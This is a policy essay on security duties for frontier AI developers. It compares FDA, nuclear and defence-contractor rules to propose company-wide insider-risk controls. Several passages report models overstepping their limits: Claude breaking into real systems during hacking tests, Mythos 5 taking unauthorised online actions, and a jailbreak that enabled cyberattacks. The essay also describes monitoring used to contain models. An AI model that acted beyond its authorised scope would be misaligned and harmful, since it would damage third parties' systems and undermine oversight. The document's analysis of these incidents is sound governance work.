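The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had a similar effect. It required a licence for any transfer to a foreign person, even an employee, according to law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

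The weights of a model sold only as an online service stay on the developer's servers, so switching off Fable did not protect its weights from theft. That wasn't the order's purpose. The government believed a jailbreak made Fable useful for cyberattacks, while Anthropic considered the weakness minor. But a regulator that withdrew approval because of poor security would also leave the weights on the developer's servers, where they could still be stolen.

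The order is also evidence that rules about models can reach staff, because it restricted which employees could use two particular models. But the restriction was poorly suited to preventing theft, because an American engineer who had taken a bribe could have kept access while a trustworthy foreign colleague lost it. Rozenshtein warned that such a control on the weights might even shut out researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

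A better law would separate permission to sell a model from the duty to guard it. The model would trigger that duty whether or not it was approved. If the regulator withdrew approval, the company would still have to protect the weights, account for every copy and delete those it didn't need, just as a shop that loses its permit to sell explosives still has to lock its storeroom. The EU code's duty already lasts until the company securely deletes the weights. Deleting every copy would end the risk of theft, but it would also destroy an expensive asset and perhaps evidence that investigators needed.

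Withdrawal is also too severe a penalty for most security failures. A regulator is unlikely to take a service away from millions of people because some administrators skipped their training, and the company knows this. Fines and orders to repair particular systems are more credible threats. ARI's proposed emergency powers include halts, recalls and orders for specific safeguards, although they would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

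Officials who approve models informally can attach any condition, including one on insider threats, by asking for it in a meeting, but outsiders can't tell whether they asked. The Cato Institute (2026) calls the current American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one because companies can hardly dispute the decisions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. These requirements would also make it easier to see whether officials had used their power to improve a company's security or for another purpose.

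### How a factory can block a drug

Approval of a product can deal with the organisation behind it, and American drug approval is the strongest example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs one at a time, but under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act it must refuse a drug if the factory's methods, facilities and controls are inadequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The FDA can therefore refuse a pill that has been proven to work because inspectors found contamination where the company planned to make it.

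The company's application lists the sites that will make the drug, including contractors' sites. The FDA decides which sites to inspect, and inspectors check them against detailed rules called current good manufacturing practice, which cover buildings, equipment, records and staff training. Some of these rules resemble access control, allowing only authorised people to enter restricted areas or change the master production records on a computer. If a factory falls short, the FDA can decline to approve the drug until the company fixes the factory or finds another. It can also withdraw an approval later if a factory becomes inadequate and the company doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time.

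This is still product approval, because the company receives permission to sell one drug. The same approach could work for an AI model. A law could require the company to name every site, supplier and group of staff with access to the weights, and let the regulator refuse the model if any of them failed an inspection. Model approval can therefore carry some organisation-wide duties.

But the FDA doesn't rely on approval alone. Its manufacturing rules apply to drug factories whether or not an application is pending, and they cover many non-prescription medicines that companies may sell without individual approval. Under the Act, a drug from a factory that breaks the rules counts as adulterated even if the drug itself has no defect. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 generic drugs from two factories of Ranbaxy, an Indian company, because of how the factories operated,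 without having to find a fault in each drug.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, finds broad talk of "an FDA for AI" too blunt and examines the agency's functions separately. That is useful here because approval gives a drug company a strong reason to cooperate, while the manufacturing rules define what a good factory looks like for both the company and the inspectors. The company cooperates because it can't earn anything from a new drug without approval. AI security has no agreed equivalent of the manufacturing rules, since RAND's lists are not a standard and the draft for level 5 covers only part of what a company would need.

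### How weights differ from pills

When the FDA refuses a drug because of a dirty factory, it keeps the drug from patients. But a regulator that refuses a model because of poor security leaves the weights where a thief could already reach them, and only pressures the company to improve. That pressure could be very strong for a product, but it would be much weaker for an internal model that the company never planned to sell.

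The FDA can also test a pill for contamination, but a model gives the same answers whether or not it is well guarded, so the regulator has to inspect the company. A drug maker can recall a bad batch and produce the next one properly, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

Good manufacturing practice mainly guards against mistakes and carelessness, although inspectors sometimes catch fraud as well. A spy, unlike contamination, can learn when an inspection is due and behave well until it is over. Passing an inspection is therefore weaker evidence that an AI company is safe from espionage than that a drug factory makes safe pills.

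Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine. They argue that a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Their comparison is convincing for weight security, because one careless change can expose a model that was safe from theft the day before. It is less fair to drug approval, since factories keep making new batches and the FDA keeps inspecting the factories. Drug law shows that lawmakers can combine approval of products with continuing checks on the companies that make them.

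American law handles drug theft separately from drug approval. A company that manufactures opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, protect its stock against theft, and report any thefts. Its registration covers a kind of business at a particular site and can include several drugs. FDA approval of a painkiller addresses whether it is safe, effective and properly made, but the duty to stop employees from stealing it comes mainly from the registration system. That system is the closer parallel for the theft of model weights, and it supports placing the security duty on the company.

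### What regulating the company would add

Ball argued in April 2025 that lawmakers should regulate frontier developers as companies rather than regulate individual models, because what counts as a model changes so quickly. Such rules could cover all of a firm's models, internal or public, as well as its research practices, internal processes and security. He and Ramakrishnan later suggested, as an illustration, that a law might apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

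If the company with four models met that threshold, the rule could cover all four at once, along with the old server and the training techniques. Nobody would have to decide where one model ended and the next began. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on any models it is "training, storing, or deploying", and report major decisions in between. Including stored models is important for security because a thief can steal a model that nobody is using.

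A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers involved, such tricks would be obvious. They also raise a more serious difficulty, which is that smaller companies below the threshold may eventually be able to build dangerous models. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers.

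Regulating the company also doesn't guarantee that it will guard its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, mentioning options that range from disclosure rules to the kind of oversight nuclear plants have, with licensed sites, continuous inspection and security clearances. They concede that it isn't obvious how, or even whether, to regulate insider threats and algorithmic secrets. Ball's own list of seven possible safeguards for frontier AI, which he says is incomplete, includes customer monitoring and government testing but not protection of weights.

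Ball proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify companies that volunteer. In return, the companies would get protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. This wouldn't cover misuse by someone who stole the weights, so a company worried mainly about theft would gain little from it. Certifiers could still require good security for certification, but they would have to choose to do so.

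An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The organisation would enforce them itself, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch was considering such a body. Compulsory membership would prevent the least secure developer from opting out, which it could do under Ball's voluntary scheme.

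Goemans and colleagues accept much of the case for governing companies but call this approach "a foundational layer rather than a standalone solution", partly because it works poorly for openly available models and for development spread among many groups. That limit matters less for the theft of unreleased weights, because those weights belong to a company that is trying to keep them secret.

Their second concern is that licences may favour large, established companies. Security requirements do place a heavier burden on small companies. Under RAND's staffing rule for level 3, a start-up with 100 employees would need 24 security staff, or 24% of its workforce, while a company with 5,000 would need 250, or 5%. A small developer with a very dangerous model may still need that much protection, but lawmakers should not require it of every small developer.

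Their third concern is box-ticking, in which a company produces policies and committees without becoming any safer. This can easily happen with insider threat programmes, because a company can record that everyone completed a course without learning whether anyone would report a suspicious colleague. But a company can tick boxes for one model just as easily. Neither company-wide rules nor rules for a single model will help much unless somebody tests whether the defences work.

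### Why the model still has to enter the rule

The security required for a model's weights should depend on how much harm a thief could do with them, which can't be judged from the company's research budget. A developer shouldn't have to build shielded rooms for a model weaker than one anyone can download for free. A law that set one level of security for everything a company owned would either waste money on weak models or leave the strongest ones poorly protected. Goemans and colleagues therefore count access controls for weights among the measures a developer should choose according to what the model can do.

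To identify the models that matter, many lawmakers use training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure, and that a high threshold leaves out smaller developers. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what anyone can achieve with better software or more computing. They accept that the model remains important, but expect rules aimed only at models to become less effective as improvements in software and computing matter more.

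Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger, and that a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would create a bad incentive. If a company must pay for a new data centre when it discovers that a model can help design viruses, it has a reason not to look for that ability. This is a serious problem for security rules, but company-based regulation doesn't solve it, because a licence that required stronger protection for more capable models would create the same incentive. To avoid this, the regulator could test the models itself, or require strong protection until the company had shown that a model was harmless. Anthropic's earlier policy took roughly the second approach.

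The two sides disagree less about content than their labels suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties will concern particular models, and Goemans and colleagues treat governance of the company as a foundation. For shared systems, the practical question is which model should set the standard. In the company with four models, an approval law based on sales would base the login system's standard on the abilities of the model being sold. But anyone who controls that system can also reach the more capable internal model. The login system therefore has to be secure enough for the most capable model it can unlock, whether or not the company ever asks permission to sell that model.

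## What would a company-wide security and insider-risk duty contain?

In the United States, nuclear operators and defence contractors have security duties that don't depend on the approval of any single product. A nuclear operator must guard its plant, whoever designed the reactor. A defence contractor needs a clearance for the whole company before it can receive classified work. These rules contain most of what a duty on AI developers would need, and the two industries' records show how such a duty can fail.

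### A certified reactor still needs guards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a standard reactor design under Part 52 of the federal nuclear regulations, and several operators may then build it. Plant security falls under Part 73, where *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* makes each licence holder responsible for security at its own site, including accounting for local conditions that the designer could not have known about.

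A nuclear plant's operator must have its security in place before any nuclear fuel arrives. It may give unescorted access only to people whose jobs require it, and must keep a list of everyone who holds a key or password. Before letting someone in, it checks lists shared across the industry for people other plants have barred. If there is a credible threat, nobody may be alone in areas with vital equipment.

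The operator also needs an insider mitigation programme to check that people are trustworthy before they get unescorted access, and to keep checking afterwards. It combines vetting, drug and alcohol testing, cybersecurity and physical security. The NRC's guide for operators, *Insider Mitigation Program*, describes one approach that the regulator's staff consider acceptable.

The NRC tests the results with mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to fight its way to vital equipment. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, it ran 33 of these exercises in 2025, almost all at power plants. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Inspectors also recorded 64 security findings that year, 62 of them in the least serious categories. That was 48% fewer than in 2024, but the NRC did fewer inspections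 and changed its methods, so the drop is weak evidence that plants became safer. The mock attacks are better evidence, although they test guards more than staff vetting.

The NRC is now loosening this system. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, an April 2026 Nuclear News article, reports that by 2028 operators will lead the mock attacks instead of the NRC, which will observe and choose the target. Routine security inspection will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. An NRC official said operators know their plants best and would make the exercises more realistic. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman, who directs the group's work on nuclear power safety, called the new exercises "stage-managed" and warned of conflicts of interest.

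For AI, Lyman's objection is the more convincing argument. An operator's knowledge of its plant can improve an exercise, but the operator also has a reason to prefer an exercise it will pass. The NRC can let operators help plan the mock attack while keeping control of it.

### A clearance for the whole company

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in Part 117, bars defence contractors and their employees from seeing classified information until a government agency has cleared the company. The company must exist under American law, have a record of lawful conduct and be sufficiently free of foreign control. It can then receive classified work, contract by contract, up to the level of its clearance. Other agencies generally accept the clearance without repeating the checks. A similar arrangement for AI would reduce the risk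 that two officials give a company contradictory orders about the same login system.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires each contractor to name a senior manager who is accountable for the site and can't delegate that accountability. The senior manager appoints a security officer and an official who runs the insider threat programme, though one person may do both jobs. The programme must gather, combine and report warning signs from across the company. Each year the company inspects its own security and the senior manager certifies the result in writing. Government reviewers also visit, sometimes without notice.

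If a contractor's security falls short, the government can suspend its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. An AI regulator could likewise forbid new training runs while a company repaired its security, without taking a service away from millions of people. Revoking a clearance is a stronger penalty and would be harder to copy. The contractor must then return or dispose of its classified material, but much of that material came from the government, whereas an AI developer owns its model weights.

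The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this system in April 2026. GAO (2026) found that the responsible Pentagon agency had carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, with over 470 staff and a budget of more than $160 million. It documented 815 violations. Nearly 60% of these were "data spills", in which classified information appeared on an unclassified system, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Most of the spills were probably accidents. However, the count includes only violations that somebody noticed.

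The agency oversees more than 12,500 facilities, according to *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of the same audit on k4i.pages.dev. It reviewed about 37% of them that year, or fewer if some had more than one review. The share was similar in fiscal 2016, when the agency's predecessor was unable to review about 60% of facilities, according to an earlier GAO report. A company-wide duty can therefore be in force for years while most companies go a year or more without a visit.

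Senior staff can also defeat such a system. Peter Williams, the general manager of an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker. Lawfare notes that Williams had once worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports the prison sentence and an order to forfeit $1.3 million. It is unclear whether the stolen tools fell under Part 117, so the case does not directly test those rules, but it is a good reason to apply an insider threat programme to the most senior staff.

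### The parts of a duty for AI developers

The table adapts these rules to a company that holds frontier models.

| Part | Existing rule | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Defence: an accountable senior manager and a named insider-threat official | An executive who answers to the board, and an insider-risk head who can suspend anyone's access |
| Vetting | Nuclear: checks before unescorted access and afterwards | Checks on everyone who can reach weights, the systems that control them or secret training techniques |
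| Least access | Nuclear: entry only for people whose work requires it | Permissions that expire, for staff, software and AI agents |
| Two-person approval | Nuclear: nobody alone in vital areas during a credible threat | A second person for every copy of the weights and every change to who may copy them |
| Register of copies | Nuclear: a record of everyone with a key or password | A list of every copy of the weights and every account that can reach it |
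| Monitoring | Defence: one programme that combines warning signs | Logs from all projects in one place, with people who can investigate them |
| Outside testing | Nuclear: mock attacks | Hired attackers who start with an employee's account |
| Incident reports | Defence: reports of possible insider threats | Prompt reports of theft or attempted theft, whether or not anyone is hurt |

Some parts need substantive changes. The head of insider risk should not report to the head of research, because the most important suspensions may involve senior researchers. Vetting has to cover people who never handle model weights, since Linwei Ding took documents about chips and software.

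Permissions that expire can greatly reduce risk. If 100 engineers have permanent access to the weights, their accounts are open to misuse for a total of 876,000 hours a year. If each engineer needs access for only two hours a week, temporary permissions reduce the total to 10,400 hours, or about 1.2% of that. A thief with a stolen password would also usually have to request access first, which gives a colleague a chance to notice. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

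A register of weights is harder to keep than a register of keys. Nuclear operators account for their keys and passwords at least once a year, but an engineer can copy a checkpoint in an afternoon. An AI developer would therefore need software that searches continuously for unregistered copies, including in places where nobody expects to find any.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a different search. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic later disclosed in an assessment that the scan had missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

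### A level set by the most capable model

A company-wide duty needs a way to set how strict it is, and the contractor rules could serve as a model. If a company has several cleared sites, its home office must have a clearance at least as high as that of the highest-cleared site, because the people there oversee everything.

For an AI developer, the regulator would first give each model a level according to the harm a thief could do with its weights. Each system would then take the level of the most dangerous model within its reach:

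level of a system = highest level among the models whose weights someone in control of that system could copy

In the company with four models, suppose the internal model needs RAND's security level 4, the product and its helpful-only copy need level 3, and the old model needs only level 1.

| System | Weights within reach | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | All four models | 4 |
| Researchers' cluster | Internal model and helpful-only copy | 4 |
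| Servers that answer customers | Product | 3 |
| Old server with a working password for shared storage | All four models | 4 |
| Old server after someone cancels the password | Old model | 1 |

The rule also counts unreleased models, and systems cost less to protect once they can no longer reach the internal model. For parts of the duty that can't be divided, such as the insider threat programme, the most capable model the company holds would determine the level of protection.

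A company might claim that two systems are separate when they aren't. Hired attackers could test such a claim by starting on a level 1 system and trying to reach the level 4 weights.

The security level also has to be known before the weights exist, just as a reactor needs its security in place before fuel arrives. The developer could forecast the new model's abilities from its earlier models and the computing power it plans to use, and the regulator could require the higher level when the forecast was uncertain. If the finished model was more dangerous than expected, the developer would have to stop making copies and move the weights to a small isolated network until its security met the level the model required.

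Levels should also fall once anyone can download an equally capable model. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed something comparable for reactors whose design makes a serious release of radiation practically impossible. If the operator could show that the attackers it must plan for could not cause such a release, even with no guards or staff to stop them, most of the physical security rules would no longer apply, though rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting still could. As in the NRC's proposal, a duty on the operator can still depend on what an attacker could do with the product.

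### Who would check, and who would see the results

The company's own yearly inspection is the least expensive check, and a named executive at least has to sign a document, but it can't be the only check. Illinois will require private auditors from 2028, though they will measure each company against its own framework. A government inspector could measure all companies against a common standard and would not depend on them for future business.

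Inspection need not require a huge staff. The NRC's old figure of 287 hours, apparently for each plant, is about seven weeks for one inspector. The EU code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to come under its strictest duties, so a regulator could spend much longer at each. Hiring inspectors would be harder, because they would need to understand both AI clusters and espionage and could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

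Anthropic's agreement with the research group METR, which is investigating the four break-ins, shows how much access an outsider can get. METR can read records from outside the period of the break-ins and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. However, Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and the investigation concerns the behaviour of its models more than the protection of their weights. A legal duty would give the inspector this access even if the company expected unfavourable findings.

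The NRC publishes how many security findings it made and whether any plant has a problem above the lowest grade, but keeps the details of the serious findings secret. Congress receives both public and classified versions of the annual report. An AI regulator could publish the security level each company must meet, the date of its last inspection and whether it passed. Publishing a failure would tell attackers something, but states that want the weights are probably already looking for weaknesses, while customers and lawmakers have no other way to learn whether a company passed.

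The regulator's files would become a target because they would describe the defences of every leading developer. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the company and taking away only their conclusions.

### What governments could supply

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Insider threat program* makes government agencies responsible for overseeing contractors' programmes. Agencies must also help contractors by giving them access to relevant data, a way to report threats and advice on training.

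AI developers can't search government records themselves, so they would benefit from the same help. An agency could warn a company that a foreign service was trying to recruit its engineers, or that a supplier was a front. The NRC's June proposal also mentions a useful FBI service that automatically alerts an employer when someone who has had a fingerprint check is arrested, so the employer has less need to repeat the check every few years.

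Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could enforce security duties, even on companies that sell nothing, by allowing only compliant developers to gather the huge numbers of advanced chips that frontier training requires. The threat of a sales ban would not affect a company that kept its only model in-house.

Government help has its own risks. An agency that supplies information about employees may want information about them in return, and a company that depends on official warnings will find it harder to refuse the government's other requests. A law could limit what each side may share and for what purpose.

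### What the duty would cost

Anthropic's reorganisation in 2026 gives some idea of how such a duty could affect research and products. From early April, the company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met their targets and could return to their earlier work. This was a large disruption for a few months, and Anthropic said in August that it still did not have adequate security for its most capable models.

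The nuclear industry's costs are spread over many years. The NRC estimates that its June proposal to loosen rules would save operators and the regulator about $45 million to $52 million a year. That figure is not the full cost of nuclear security, and the NRC has orders from the president to reduce burdens. The proposal was apparently still not final in late October, because *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under those orders.

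The proposal also bears on privacy. The NRC wants to keep the credit check before someone first gets access, but stop repeating it. It says experience has shown that repeat checks add little, and that updated criminal records and observation by colleagues reveal problems better. If that is right, an AI developer could check its engineers' finances only when hiring them, and train managers to notice when someone is in trouble. Observation by colleagues is intrusive in a different way, though, and can easily turn into suspicion of anyone unusual.

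The industry's shared list of barred people raises a similar problem. It would stop an engineer fired by one AI company for copying weights from joining another the next month. But there are so few frontier developers that a mistaken entry could end a career. People on such a list would need to know they are on it and be able to appeal to someone outside the company that listed them.

Rules based on nationality would do more damage. Contractors' security officials must normally be American citizens, and the company itself must be American. AI developers employ many researchers from abroad, and a broad citizenship rule could drive some of them to foreign competitors. Such a rule would have kept Williams, an Australian, out of his job, but also every honest Australian. Vetting people individually costs more but treats fewer of them unfairly. Governments may still want citizenship rules for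 a few posts that involve classified warnings.

The contractor rules ease the burden on small firms by letting one employee hold several security posts and related companies share an insider threat programme. Small AI developers could also share guards, vetting staff and secure computing, perhaps by renting them from a larger host. If the required level of security depends on the models a company holds, most small firms would have only light duties anyway. The few that wanted to build a very dangerous model might decide to sell it or not to train it.

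### How insider monitoring can silence whistleblowers

Suppose a safety researcher notices that colleagues are copying weights without the required second approval. The researcher saves the logs, searches for other cases and contacts a regulator. The monitoring software flags the unusual searches, the large download and the message to an outsider because they closely resemble preparation for a theft. The insider-risk team suspends the researcher's account, and management learns who complained.

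Once employees know that the company logs every search, some will decide not to search, even if nobody meant to discourage them. That would seriously harm security itself, because staff are often the first to notice that a written control isn't being applied.

In the contractor system, government agencies run hotlines where employees can report security problems "without fear of reprisal", and contractors must tell their staff about them. This is only a partial answer, because the same rules encourage employees to use the company's own channels first, which is poor advice when management is the problem. California's SB 53 adds legal protection for certain AI staff and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

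A company-wide duty could remove much of the conflict because employees would not need to take documents. An employee would tell the regulator where to look, and the inspector would collect the logs. Inspectors could also routinely interview staff in private, as the contractor rules allow, so that a meeting with an inspector would not reveal who had complained.

The company could also exclude contact with the regulator from its insider threat monitoring. Someone outside the management chain could review any suspension of a person who had raised a concern. The law could protect reports to authorised officials without protecting anyone who took the weights or published a list of weaknesses. These rules would sometimes help a real spy, who might file a complaint to delay an investigation. To limit that risk, the company could still cut off the employee's access to the weights at once, as long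 as the employee kept their pay while the independent reviewer quickly decided whether the suspicion was genuine.

### Is the company too small a unit?

All four of Anthropic's reported break-ins happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had removed the model's usual safeguards for the tests, and the partner had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the first three. If so, a duty that covered only Anthropic's staff and systems might not have prevented those three, even if it had worked perfectly.

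In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests run in a sealed environment with no internet access, and the keys to the model stay outside it. Before each evaluation, the partner checks that the environment is sealed. It should also have the model look for a way out, under close supervision. The model's instructions state which systems it may attack. During the test, a monitor watches the model and, if it goes beyond its instructions, alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, and it is preparing similar ones for partners that use Mythos 5.

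These practices deal well with the mistake that had just occurred, but they are meant to contain a model rather than prevent theft. They don't cover vetting the partner's employees, a named official for insider risk or an outside check that the partner has kept its promise. Anthropic can stop working with a partner that ignores them, but it needs skilled evaluators, and there aren't many.

Some of these evaluators are government bodies. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A security duty that exempted public bodies would leave out organisations that handle some of the most dangerous versions of a model.

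The contractor rules require each company in such a chain to have its own clearance. A main contractor needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if only the subcontractors will see the secrets. If the same approach were applied to AI, each organisation that can reach the weights would have its own duty, and the developer would have to know which organisations those were.

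Cloud hosts need this most, because they hold complete copies. The argument over whether their staff count as Anthropic's insiders shows how easily people can be left out of both companies' programmes. A developer can't vet or monitor thousands of Amazon or Microsoft employees, so the host has to do it. A host that serves several developers should meet the security level required for the most dangerous model in its data centres, whoever owns it. One inspection could then count for all of its customers. Goemans and colleagues also propose rules for cloud providers, but mainly to detect misuse of computing power. They warn of unresolved problems with privacy, cost and coordination between providers.

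Data-labelling vendors usually need much lighter requirements. Their workers use a model through an interface and can't copy its weights, so requiring defence-style clearance for each of 50,000 people would be excessive. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview could do so because a vendor's platform let them use models outside their assigned work. A sensible duty would limit each worker to the assigned model, keep the usual filters on and require the vendor to report misuse. If a project needed a version of the model without safeguards, the people working on it would face stricter requirements.

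The developer would still have the widest responsibility, because it decides where the weights go. Before sending them to a new host or evaluator, it would have to check that the recipient met the required security level, and withhold the weights if the recipient didn't.
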